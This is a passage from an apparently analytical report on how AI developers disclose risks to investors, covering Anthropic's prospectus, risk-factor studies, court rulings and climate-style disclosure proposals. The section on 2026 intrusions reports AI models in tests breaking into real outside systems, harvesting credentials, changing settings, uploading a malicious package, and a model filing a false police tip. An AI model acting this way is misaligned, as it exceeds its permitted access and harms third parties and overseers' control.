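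Mowshowitz disagrees. He points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and wants to sound as much like a normal company as it can. In his view it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. State of AI had predicted in September that lawyers would describe the risk of catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. They mostly did, although they kept the word "existential".

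The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the prospectus. Anthropic was candid about events and the weaknesses of its methods, but much more guarded about how likely its own leaders think a catastrophe is. A reader learns from the sentence about concerns "within our organization" that somebody at Anthropic is worried, but not that the chief executive is, or that he has put the odds as high as one in four. Amodei's public essays are also blunter than the prospectus. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether society has the maturity to handle the power that AI will bring.

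The company has a reasonable defence. Amodei's range is a personal guess about something with no precedent, and Texas Gulf Sulphur did not require insiders to publish their guesses. Employees also disagree with one another, and a single official number would hide that. However, Anthropic could have truthfully disclosed its senior staff's public estimates to investors and explained why it does not adopt any of them, without making a forecast of its own.

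Anthropic was probably candid partly to protect itself. State of AI pointed out that if the company had played down the danger, public statements by its own head of alignment research would have contradicted it. Investors might learn less from a company whose staff don't discuss the risks publicly.

### What other developers have written

Among other AI warnings, SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks, including explicit content, misinformation and nonconsensual sexual images. These harms are real but far from catastrophic, and they come from features the company chose to sell.

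Microsoft began warning investors about AI in 2018, when it wrote that its algorithms might be flawed and its data biased. Alphabet followed in February 2019, saying that products using AI could raise new ethical, technological and legal challenges and damage its brands. Meta told investors in its report for 2024 that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services".

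None of the three companies described dangerous AI capabilities as a risk in its report for 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). Yet in May 2023, Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On this evidence, the gap between leaders' public statements and company filings was wider at Alphabet and Microsoft than it is at Anthropic. Even if AI is a smaller part of a conglomerate's business, that is a weak reason to omit a risk that would end the whole business.

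OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential. On a web page about its structure, the company once advised private investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said it might be "difficult to know what role money will play" once machines can do most human work. This warned them that their shares could become worthless even if OpenAI succeeded. When OpenAI files publicly, investors will be able to see whether the prospectus includes a similar warning.

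### Thirty thousand annual reports

Most companies that mention AI in their risk factors do not develop it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent in the reports for 2020 to 43 percent in those for 2024, about seven times the share for 2022. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk.

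In the 2024 reports, more than a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but never mentioned it when describing their business. Some may have seen a real threat from competitors or hackers, while others probably copied a paragraph that their lawyers were recommending to all their clients.

To find out what the warnings covered, the researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies: the ten largest listed US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. They sorted the sentences into four kinds of risk.

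| Average number of sentences per report | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Random companies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Companies with AI only in their risk factors | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Even the technology giants wrote more than twice as much about lawsuits and regulation as about harm to society. When they discussed societal harm, they tended to blame others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data. Meta, for example, wrote that it may not have "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with the technology. Across the 50 companies, the researchers found nothing about job losses caused by AI, its environmental costs, dangerous capabilities or the risks of many AI systems interacting.

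The study also found vague, general language in all three groups but did not measure how common it was. The sample of fifty companies is small, and a keyword search misses warnings that use other terms. The study does not mention catastrophe, which is still informative about the technology giants because all ten were in the sample. It predates the events of 2026, and newer reports may well disclose more.

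### Do investors learn more from specific warnings?

Boilerplate is lawyers' term for standard wording that could appear in almost any company's filing. Researchers have tested whether it matters by comparing the text of filings with what later happened to the companies' shares.

The most direct evidence comes from Hope, Hu and Lu (2016). They used software to count the names, places, dates and amounts in each company's risk factors and divided the count by the length of the section. Share prices reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better at judging how risky those companies were. Hanley and Hoberg (2010) separated wording in prospectuses that resembled other recent prospectuses from wording that was specific to the company. They found that companies with more company-specific wording set offer prices closer to what the market would pay.

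Other studies suggest much of a typical risk factors section has little effect. Bao and Datta (2014) sorted risk factors into 30 types and found that 22 of them had no measurable influence on how much the share price moved afterwards. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that investors reacted less to new risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis than before, which fits the complaint that companies now add warnings mainly to protect themselves. However, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks write more about them, so even the length of the section gives some information about risk.

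Changes in wording from one filing to the next may be the most useful part of these disclosures. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared companies' reports with their earlier ones and found that shares in companies that had rewritten their text tended to do worse over the following months. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Prices barely moved on the day of filing, apparently because most investors had not noticed the changes. Anthropic's first annual report is due by about the end of March 2027, and comparing it with the prospectus could reveal more than either document alone.

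All these studies look at ordinary risks such as lawsuits, competition and debt. A company that writes specifically usually has something specific to report, so the research cannot separate the effect of specific writing from the effect of the news itself. This hardly matters to investors, but it matters to regulators because a rule requiring every company to write specifically would not give every company something useful to report.

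Specificity is also different from importance. A sentence listing a dozen regulators would score well on Hope, Hu and Lu's measure, while Anthropic's sentence about existential risk, which contains no name, date or number, would score close to zero. Anthropic's account of a model breaking into a real computer system would probably score higher, and it is also much better evidence about the company.

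### When a "could" should be a "did"

A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, established this for technology companies.

The first concerned Google+, Alphabet's social network. In March 2018 Google discovered a bug that for about three years had let outside developers see data that users had marked private. An internal memo warned executives that disclosing the bug would probably attract regulators immediately. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, which described the damage a security failure could do, had not materially changed. After *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October, Alphabet's shares fell and investors sued.

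Alphabet argued that it had already fixed the bug, so there was nothing left to disclose. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and let the main claims go ahead. It held that a warning only about "as-yet-unrealized risks and contingencies" can mislead a reasonable investor when some of those risks have already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

Facebook (now Meta) learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained its users' data. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that Facebook had presented the risk as hypothetical when "that exact risk had already transpired". One judge dissented in part, arguing that the warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet happened when Facebook filed the report. The majority thought the warning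 could still mislead investors into assuming that no serious misuse had occurred.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Courts elsewhere may disagree with the Ninth Circuit. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that people do not read a warning about future harm as a statement about the present. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI are based in California and Microsoft is based in Washington state, so the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule would apply to most suits against AI developers. SpaceX is based in Texas, which is in a different circuit.

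The SEC has applied the same idea. Facebook paid it $100 million in 2019 over the Cambridge Analytica warnings. In 2024 the SEC fined Unisys, an IT services company, $4 million for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data. Two Republican commissioners dissented from the 2024 action, and Republicans have run the agency since January 2025, so investors' lawsuits are probably the greater threat now.

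SpaceX's warning about Grok shows how easily a company can run into this problem. By the time SpaceX went public, Grok had already produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union had opened investigations in January 2026. A warning that such images might appear would be safe only if SpaceX also told investors that Grok had already produced them.

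### The intrusions of 2026

Anthropic first announced the four escapes from its cybersecurity tests between July 30 and September 9, 2026. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation. According to Mills, the model that used a stored password to take over another organisation's system also collected more credentials and changed settings there. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

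Anthropic disclosed the four intrusions in its prospectus and wrote that its safeguards "have been" circumvented before adding that they might be again. If it had left out the incidents and warned only that its models could one day act outside its control, investors would have had a good argument under the Ninth Circuit's rulings that they had been misled. A company that wants to avoid Alphabet's mistake should write its warnings much as Anthropic did.

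Other sentences in the section are still hypothetical. Anthropic wrote that misaligned behaviour could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". That sounds like what had just happened, but the sentence is about the company's internal use of its models, not tests, and a court would read it together with the disclosure of the intrusions.

Investors would also have to show that an omission was material. The direct costs were probably trivial, as the section on loss contingencies explained. Anthropic had announced the incidents before it filed, so they were already part of the total mix of information. But the judges in Texas Gulf Sulphur cared about what a single drill core showed about the ground, not what the core was worth. Similarly, an intrusion that costs a few thousand dollars can be important evidence about whether a developer can control its next model.

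How a company describes an incident also matters. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An investor who read only the first finding would not know that the company considered the behaviour misaligned.

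Companies also have to decide which incidents to include. ABC News reported that, according to Philadelphia police, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a murder investigation in July. A false tip would not move the share price, and a company that listed every such event would produce the avalanche of trivial information that the U.S. Supreme Court warned against in TSC. But if a company describes four incidents in detail, investors may assume that nothing else worth mentioning has happened.

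Other developers have had the same problem as Anthropic. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and in September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Alphabet must update their risk factors in quarterly reports when those risks change materially. Both have already lost in the Ninth Circuit over warnings that something "could" happen when it already had, so their lawyers should know the danger of describing an AI model's unauthorised access that way.

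The rulings can force a company to disclose the small failures that come before a disaster, if it knows about them. They don't help with unprecedented disasters, because a warning that AI "could" cause a pandemic is accurate as long as AI hasn't caused one. They also don't require a company to say how likely a disaster is, what it would cost or how the business would cope.

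## Climate-style disclosure and proposals for an AI version

In the risk factors, a company only has to describe a danger in words. In climate disclosure, it also explains who is responsible for the risk, how the business would cope if things went badly, and which figures it uses to track it. An SEC advisory committee and several researchers have proposed AI disclosures that borrow parts of this approach, but none of their proposals has become a rule.

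### The Task Force's four headings

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures in 2015 because it feared that investors were misjudging climate risk. In 2017 the Task Force recommended eleven disclosures under four headings.

| Heading | What the company discloses | Example from an electricity company |
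|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the board oversees climate risk and what managers do about it | A board committee reviews wildfire risk every quarter |
| Strategy | The risks it faces in the short, medium and long term, and how it would fare in different futures | What a high carbon price would do to its coal plants |
| Risk management | How it finds, ranks and handles the risks | How often it inspects power lines, and when it switches them off in high winds |
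| Metrics and targets | The figures it tracks, including emissions, and its progress towards any goals | Tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, and fires its lines started |

Under these headings, PG&E's investors might have learned before the 2017 and 2018 fires how often the company inspected its power lines and how many fires those lines had started. They could also have compared the figures from year to year.

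The Task Force wanted every company to report on governance and risk management, but let companies leave out strategy and metrics if the information was immaterial. This split could help with tail risk, because a company that thought a disaster too unlikely to be material would still have to explain who was watching for it.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Scenario analysis means describing how a business would fare under several specified futures, without giving their probabilities. The Task Force asked companies to include a future in which the world limits warming to 2°C or less.

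Suppose a cement maker emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and earns $1 billion. In the International Energy Agency's scenario for reaching global net zero emissions by 2050, rich countries charge about $140 a tonne in 2030. At that price the cement maker would owe about $700 million a year unless it cut its emissions. In a scenario with little climate policy, it would pay almost nothing for carbon but might lose more working days to floods.

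The cement maker doesn't have to decide which future is more likely, since investors can judge that themselves. This approach suits AI companies, which can estimate the size of a loss much better than its probability. But a company can mislead investors by choosing mild scenarios, or by assuming that its customers would bear the whole cost.

### The international standard

The International Sustainability Standards Board issued its climate standard, IFRS S2, in June 2023 and kept the Task Force's four headings. The Task Force disbanded a few months later. The board belongs to the same foundation as the body that writes IAS 37.

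Companies that apply IFRS S2 must carry out scenario analysis, using a method that suits their resources. They must also report three kinds of emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own chimneys and vehicles, Scope 2 from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers and customers, such as drivers who burn an oil company's petrol.

The most useful passage for tail risk is in a companion standard, IFRS S1. It requires a company judging materiality to consider whether information about "low-probability and high-impact outcomes" might be material, either individually or in combination. A developer that estimated a 0.1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe would therefore find it harder to leave that risk undisclosed under a rule modelled on the international standards than under Item 303.

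A developer could still avoid giving numbers. IFRS S2 lets a company leave out figures for future financial effects if they would be too uncertain to be useful, as long as it explains why and describes the effects in words. Most developers would probably say that figures for a pandemic are too uncertain.

IFRS S2 applies only where a government or stock exchange adopts it, and the United States has not done so. Hong Kong's exchange based its climate rules on the standard, so MiniMax, the Chinese AI developer listed there, has a framework for reporting climate risks but no equivalent for the risks of its models.

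### The SEC's 2024 climate rule

The SEC proposed its own climate rule in March 2022, drawing on the Task Force's framework and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used method for counting emissions, according to Sidley's *SEC Finalizes Climate-Related Disclosure Rules Ushering in a New Era* (2024). The final version of March 2024 was weaker and dropped Scope 3 reporting. According to the SEC's *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures* (2024), it would have required companies to describe any board oversight of climate risk, how material climate risks affected their strategy, how they managed those risks, and any targets that could materially affect the business. Larger companies would also have had to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, if material, and pay an outside firm to check them.

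This rule would have been a poor model for disclosing the risk of an AI catastrophe. It covered climate risks that had materially affected the company or were "reasonably likely" to, much the same test that lets companies leave remote events out of management's discussion. Companies had to describe scenario analysis only if they used it, so a company that had never analyzed a severe scenario had none to report. Only the requirement to describe board oversight applied whether or not the risks were material.

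The rule's most specific numerical requirement concerned the cost of severe weather. According to Deloitte's *Comprehensive Analysis of the SEC's Landmark Climate Disclosure Rule* (2024), a company would have had to report its weather-related expenses and losses in the notes to its accounts once they reached 1 percent of its pre-tax profit or loss or $100,000, whichever was larger. For costs and charges that affect the balance sheet, such as replacing a ruined building, the threshold was 1 percent of shareholders' equity or $500,000, whichever was larger.

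For example, a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million that spent $3 million cleaning up after a hurricane would have crossed the $2 million threshold. It would have had to report the cost even if its insurer reimbursed all of it, because the rule compared costs with the threshold before subtracting insurance payments.

If the storm was a "significant contributing factor" in the damage, the company counted the whole cost, without having to work out the storm's share or whether climate change had caused the storm. An AI rule could likewise make a developer count its own full costs from any incident to which its model contributed significantly, without waiting for courts to divide the blame. A developer with a pre-tax profit of $20 billion would have to report once those costs reached $200 million. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests probably cost far less than that, and a future pandemic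 would not count because the threshold covers only costs that a company has already recorded.

The rule also had a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong. It would have shielded companies from private lawsuits over their scenario analysis, climate targets, internal carbon prices and plans for a low-carbon economy, but not over statements of historical fact. A 1995 law already protects many forecasts by listed companies, but not those made in a company's first public share sale, which the climate rule would have covered. A similar provision for AI would weaken one of lawyers' main reasons for keeping estimates of catastrophe out of a prospectus.

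### A rule that never took effect

The SEC adopted the rule by three votes to two on March 6, 2024. Opponents sued because they thought the SEC had gone too far, and some environmental groups sued because they thought the rule did too little to protect investors. The SEC then stayed the rule on April 4. On March 27, 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule in court.

That July the SEC asked the court to decide the case anyway, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026). The court declined, and in September it put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule.

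The rescission was not yet final in August 2026. One Stop ESG's *SEC Climate Rule Status Update* (2026) reported on August 10 that the comment period had closed a week earlier and that no court had ruled on whether the climate rule was lawful. Companies do not have to follow the rule during the stay. They must still report material climate risks under the older rules, according to 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*.

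The SEC's reasons for rescinding its climate disclosure rules would also apply to an AI rule. In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC argued that it lacked the authority to write "dozens of pages of highly specific disclosure rules" about a single topic. It also preferred to let each company judge what is material to its own business, and thought that investors who want more information can ask for it.

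An AI rule could answer the SEC's objection to the climate rule's cost. The climate rule would have applied to nearly every public company, whereas a rule on catastrophic AI risk might cover only a handful of developers, so the total cost of an AI rule would be much lower. But it would still be a rule about one topic, and the question of the SEC's authority to issue it would remain.

Some investors reject the idea that they can simply ask companies for information. Nina Chen, who works on climate finance for New York City's comptroller, said in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) that large funds can get their asset managers to question companies, but that this is costly and inefficient. Small investors can rarely do it at all.

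California's own climate disclosure laws are also in trouble. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the state go ahead with Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting but blocked Scope 3 reporting (Mirza, 2026, *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision*). It also blocked SB 261, a separate law that requires companies to publish reports on climate risk along the Task Force's lines. The SB 261 reports are the closest to what an AI tail-risk rule would require.

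### The advisory committee's proposal

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted for the AI recommendations that Atkins had rebuffed at the same meeting. Companies would define AI, describe their boards' oversight of it, and report separately on its material effects on their internal operations and on their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They would put this information under existing Items of Regulation S-K and have up to a year to prepare.

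The committee relied on figures showing that 60 percent of S&P 500 companies considered AI a material risk but only 15 percent disclosed anything about how their boards oversaw it. It thought disclosures were inconsistent partly because companies had no agreed definition of AI and found its effects on their operations hard to measure.

Atkins, who thought the existing rules were enough, urged the SEC to "resist the temptation" to write detailed requirements for each new thing that affects a business. Hester Peirce, another commissioner, questioned whether disclosures should "force conformity" when companies use AI in such different ways.

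Atkins's reply is convincing for existing claims, such as the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic. The accounting rules already cover these, and a new AI section would add little. His reply is much weaker for catastrophe liability, which the existing rules let a company describe without estimating its cost. The committee's recommendations would not have done much about this either. They were designed for airlines that use AI to set fares and drug companies that use it in research, and apart from the item on board oversight, they have little bearing on a developer whose model might help someone make a weapon.

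### An AI section and prompt incident reports

The most detailed plan is *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation. It is modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents. Each year, a company would explain in its Form 10-K how it uses AI, who is accountable for it, how it tests and monitors its systems, and which outside models, data sources or cloud providers it depends on. It would tag the main facts in a machine-readable format so that analysts could compare companies.

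Between annual reports, the company would report material AI incidents on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events, usually within four business days. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of a supplier's model. The company would have to report a model change or failure only if it meaningfully affected the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances.

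To show that a gap exists, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified the tone of those with enough text, rating 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Most filings were about business deals or financial results, and few mentioned safety. The count does not measure how many incidents companies left unreported, because it includes only what they filed. The mostly positive tone may also reflect companies having had more good news than bad.

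The plan would also cover developers that are not publicly listed. Since 2012, a private company can have up to 2,000 shareholders of record before it must file public reports, up from 500, and a fund that pools money from many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors inside such funds and limit private fundraising. They suggest a lifetime cap of $1 billion or 250 shareholders, either of which OpenAI would have passed long ago.

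The plan deliberately leaves out catastrophe. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, contrast two stories about AI risk, one about a runaway superintelligence and the other about companies competing for profit, and argue that "only one belongs in corporate filings". They regard AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and think its dangers come from markets rather than rogue models.

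A year later, Anthropic put both stories in its prospectus. They are harder to separate than Strauss and O'Reilly suggest, because commercial pressure could help cause a loss of control by pushing a developer to rush a model to stay ahead of its rivals. A better argument for leaving superintelligence out is that human extinction gives investors no reason to prefer one company's shares to another's. That argument does not apply to a smaller disaster that ruins one developer but not its rivals.

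The test for incident reports would also miss some of the best warnings. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests apparently cost the company little, so it could reasonably have decided that it did not need to file. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies track how often their models produce harmful output and how often users get around the safeguards. A sudden rise would prompt the company's lawyers to consider a filing but would not by itself require one.

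### A statement of harm to others

Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, wants developers to report external harm as well. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, his article, proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement".

One part of the statement would cover people who rely too much on AI and lose their skills. The company would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. The statement could also cover harms recorded in a register that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register's 103 entries draw on investigations, court cases, news stories and technical reports.

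The proposal has some legal basis at Anthropic. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, the company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results. OpenAI's main business is also a public benefit corporation, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are not, so this duty does not apply to them.

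A register of past harms is good evidence about harms that recur, but it has no entry for a disaster that has never happened. To cover tail risk, a Public Risk Statement would also need scenarios.

### A specimen disclosure

Larkmoor AI is an invented developer worth $300 billion, with $40 billion in cash. Its disclosure uses the Task Force's headings. In the last column, "anyone" means a person with only public information, and "an auditor" means an independent checker with access to Larkmoor's records and systems.

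| Heading | What Larkmoor writes | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Three independent directors sit on our safety committee. | Anyone |
| Governance | The committee met nine times this year and delayed one release. | An auditor |
| Strategy | We tested our latest model for six weeks before release, down from ten weeks for the one before. | An auditor |
| Strategy | The two scenarios below would cost us $22 billion and $7 billion. | Anyone, but only the arithmetic |
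| Risk management | An outside laboratory tests each new model for help with biological weapons and publishes its findings. | Anyone |
| Risk management | Our insurance pays at most $500 million for any one event. | An auditor |
| Metrics | Our filters stopped 99.2 percent of 50,000 test requests for help with biological weapons, up from 98.6 percent last year. | An auditor |
| Metrics | Our models entered outside computer systems without permission three times this year. | An auditor, or the systems' owners |
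| Metrics | We put the yearly chance of the biological attack below between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. | Nobody |

The scenarios are a biological attack and a faulty software update.

| | Biological attack | Faulty update | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | An attacker uses our model to make a pathogen that kills 20,000 people | Our AI agents corrupt data at 40,000 business customers in one day | Nobody |
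| Total harm | $200 billion, at $10 million per death | $20 billion, at $500,000 per customer | Anyone, but only the arithmetic |
| Damages we pay | $20 billion, if courts give us 10 percent of the blame | $6 billion, because our contracts limit claims to $150,000 per customer | Nobody for the blame, an auditor for the contracts |
| Profit we lose | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nobody |
| Insurance pays | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | An auditor |
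| Our total cost | $22 billion | $7 billion | Anyone, but only the arithmetic |
| Harm left with others | $180 billion | $14 billion | Anyone, but only the arithmetic |

The result of the first scenario depends largely on the assumption that courts would assign Larkmoor 10 percent of the blame. At 19 percent, its costs would use up all its cash. Nobody can check the share in advance, but investors can substitute their own figure and recalculate the result, which they can't do with a sentence saying that misuse could harm the business. Larkmoor's probability range puts the expected cost of the attack between $2.2 million and $110 million a year, so investors would learn little from the range alone.

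An auditor could check more of the lines than the public could, but an audit of a company's accounts does not cover filters or incident logs. Regulators would have to require a separate check, as the SEC's climate rule did for larger companies' emissions. Under a safe harbour like that rule's, investors could not sue over scenarios Larkmoor had made honestly, but they could still sue over a false count of break-ins.

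The last row of the scenario table, the only one that shows external harm, has no equivalent in the SEC's climate rule or IFRS S2. Larkmoor's lawyers would probably fight hard to keep that row out of the company's disclosures, since victims could quote its $200 billion figure in court.

### Where the analogy with climate fails

Emissions are easier to check than any of Larkmoor's metrics. A delivery company can calculate its emissions by multiplying the fuel it burns by a published factor, such as the 9.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gallon in Deloitte's example. At that rate, a million gallons produce 9,750 tonnes, and an outsider with the fuel invoices can repeat the calculation. Reports can still be inaccurate, but errors are easier to find.

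Larkmoor's 99.2 percent depends on which 50,000 requests it chose. A rival could report 99.9 percent on an easier test and still be more dangerous. Investors could compare Larkmoor's results from year to year if it kept the same test, but it would need to change the test as attackers developed new methods.

The amount of computing used to train a model, which a company can count, may be AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. But it is a crude guide to danger, because a small, efficient model can match the abilities of an older, larger one, and better safeguards reduce the risk without changing the amount of computing. Strauss and colleagues reject "arbitrary technical thresholds" and want companies to report effects on the business.

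Emissions figures also help outsiders estimate external harm, even when a disclosure rule is meant only for investors. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. At that value, a power company that reports emitting 10 million tonnes a year does about $1.9 billion of harm, whatever it pays for its emissions. Nobody could make a similar calculation from the number of times an AI model has broken into another company's computers.

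Companies can also use the same climate scenarios. Two cement makers that both use the International Energy Agency's carbon price will produce figures that investors can compare. AI developers have no common scenarios. If a rival identical to Larkmoor assumed that courts would give it only 2 percent of the blame for the biological attack, it would report damages of $4 billion and a total cost of $6 billion. It would look much safer than Larkmoor only because it had assumed a smaller share of the blame.

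A government agency could solve much of this problem by writing the scenarios itself, as the US government did when it asked insurers about a radioactive bomb in Atlanta. It could specify the number of deaths and the developer's share of the blame, and each developer would estimate its exposure from its own contracts, insurance and cash. The assumptions might be badly wrong, but every company would use the same ones. The agency would probably need the developers' help to write realistic scenarios, and the developers would have an incentive to make them mild.

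Unlike emissions data, published details of how a developer's safeguards fail could help someone cause a disaster. A single failure rate is probably safe to disclose, but a list of the requests that got past the safeguards would help attackers. Investors would have to rely on an auditor for those details.

Annual disclosure also suits AI less well than emissions. A company's emissions usually change slowly, so an annual figure is still useful months later. AI developers release new models several times a year, and by the time investors read an annual report, the company may have replaced the model the report describes.

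Gaps in reporting also matter less for a climate rule than for an AI rule. Climate change results from the emissions of millions of companies and households, so one company's missing report makes little difference. An AI catastrophe could come from a single developer, which might be a private company that files no reports.

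## How accurate and useful past disclosures have been

US companies have had to disclose pollution cases for decades, and newer rules cover mine safety, greenhouse gases and cyberattacks. Researchers have compared many of these disclosures with government records and what the companies did afterwards. Some companies ignored a clear legal duty to disclose, while others became measurably safer or cleaner once they had to publish a number.

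### Pollution cases that companies left out

Item 103 has a special threshold for pollution cases, and researchers can check companies' disclosures under it against the government's own list of cases. Until the SEC raised the threshold in 2020, a company had to report an environmental case brought by a government if the penalty could reach $100,000, even if that sum was trivial to the company.

In 1998 the enforcement office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studied how many companies disclosed environmental legal proceedings as required. *Request for Rulemaking for Clarification of Material Disclosures* (2002), a petition to the SEC from the Rose Foundation, a California charity, reports that 74 percent of companies failed to disclose these proceedings in their annual reports. Companies correctly disclosed 26 percent of the proceedings that involved penalties, 16 percent of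 those with a court-ordered environmental project and 4 percent of those that required a clean-up under the hazardous waste law.

The famous 74 percent figure is not very well documented. ISHN's *Toxic problems?* (2004) describes the study as unpublished, so outsiders could not easily check its method. The 74 and 26 percent add up to 100, which suggests that they are the same result and that the 74 percent may be a share of cases, not companies. The two lowest figures may also exaggerate the problem. *Environmental Disclosure* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reports that the SEC did not count clean-up costs or environmental projects towards the $100,000. Companies may therefore have had no duty to report some of those cases.

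A later study with its own sample produced nearly the same number. Andrea Romi, a researcher at the University of Arkansas, examined 309 companies that faced environmental penalties above the threshold between 1996 and 2005, and 72 percent of them did not disclose the case, according to the magazine CFO. Romi also tracked the share prices of 17 companies that did disclose, and more than half fell significantly. Romi thought investors took even a small penalty as a sign of worse to come. Seventeen companies are too few to prove much, but a fall in the share price would give other companies a reason not to disclose.

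The SEC gave companies little reason to disclose environmental sanctions. Romi said in the University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions* that violators "don't suffer any consequences". GAO found only four enforcement actions over environmental disclosure between 1977 and 2004. In 1990 the EPA agreed to send the SEC data on its cases every quarter, but the data listed individual facilities, and SEC staff could not easily tell which company owned each one. A precise disclosure threshold achieved little because nobody routinely compared companies' annual reports with the EPA's cases. The comparison would be easier for AI, since only a handful of companies develop the most capable models.

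### Contaminated land

The Superfund law of 1980 lets the EPA make companies pay to clean up the most toxic sites in the United States. Many companies may have dumped waste at the same site, and they can spend years arguing over who owes what. A developer facing claims over an AI disaster would have a similar problem, because an attacker, another developer or a careless customer might share the blame.

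Companies were slow to record environmental costs in their accounts. In a 1992 survey of 523 companies by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, 62 percent had known environmental exposures that they had not yet recorded. PropertyCasualty360's *Disclosure Rules Unmask Pollution Costs* (2006) attributes the same percentage to the SEC, so people seem to have lost track of the figure's source as they repeated it.

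Insurers also had to pay for some of the pollution, through policies they had sold to the polluters. In 1993, according to the Rose Foundation, GAO investigators read the annual reports of the 16 largest listed property insurers. Eight disclosed in their 1991 reports that they were in potentially costly litigation over environmental claims, but only three of the 16 gave a dollar figure. The insurers said no one could estimate the cost because courts disagreed too much about who was liable. AI developers can make the same argument today, citing disagreement over whether their models are products or services.

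The insurers could also judge each claim separately, so thousands of claims might stay out of a report even if their total was enormous. Crusto (2005) argued in *Endangered Green Reports* that a company should add up all its environmental liabilities before deciding whether they are material. Companies told GAO that such totals could mislead investors, because a company with a small share of the blame at many sites might look the same as one with sole responsibility for a few. Adding up AI claims seems sensible when they have a common cause, such as one faulty model. Some company representatives accepted that principle for pollution.

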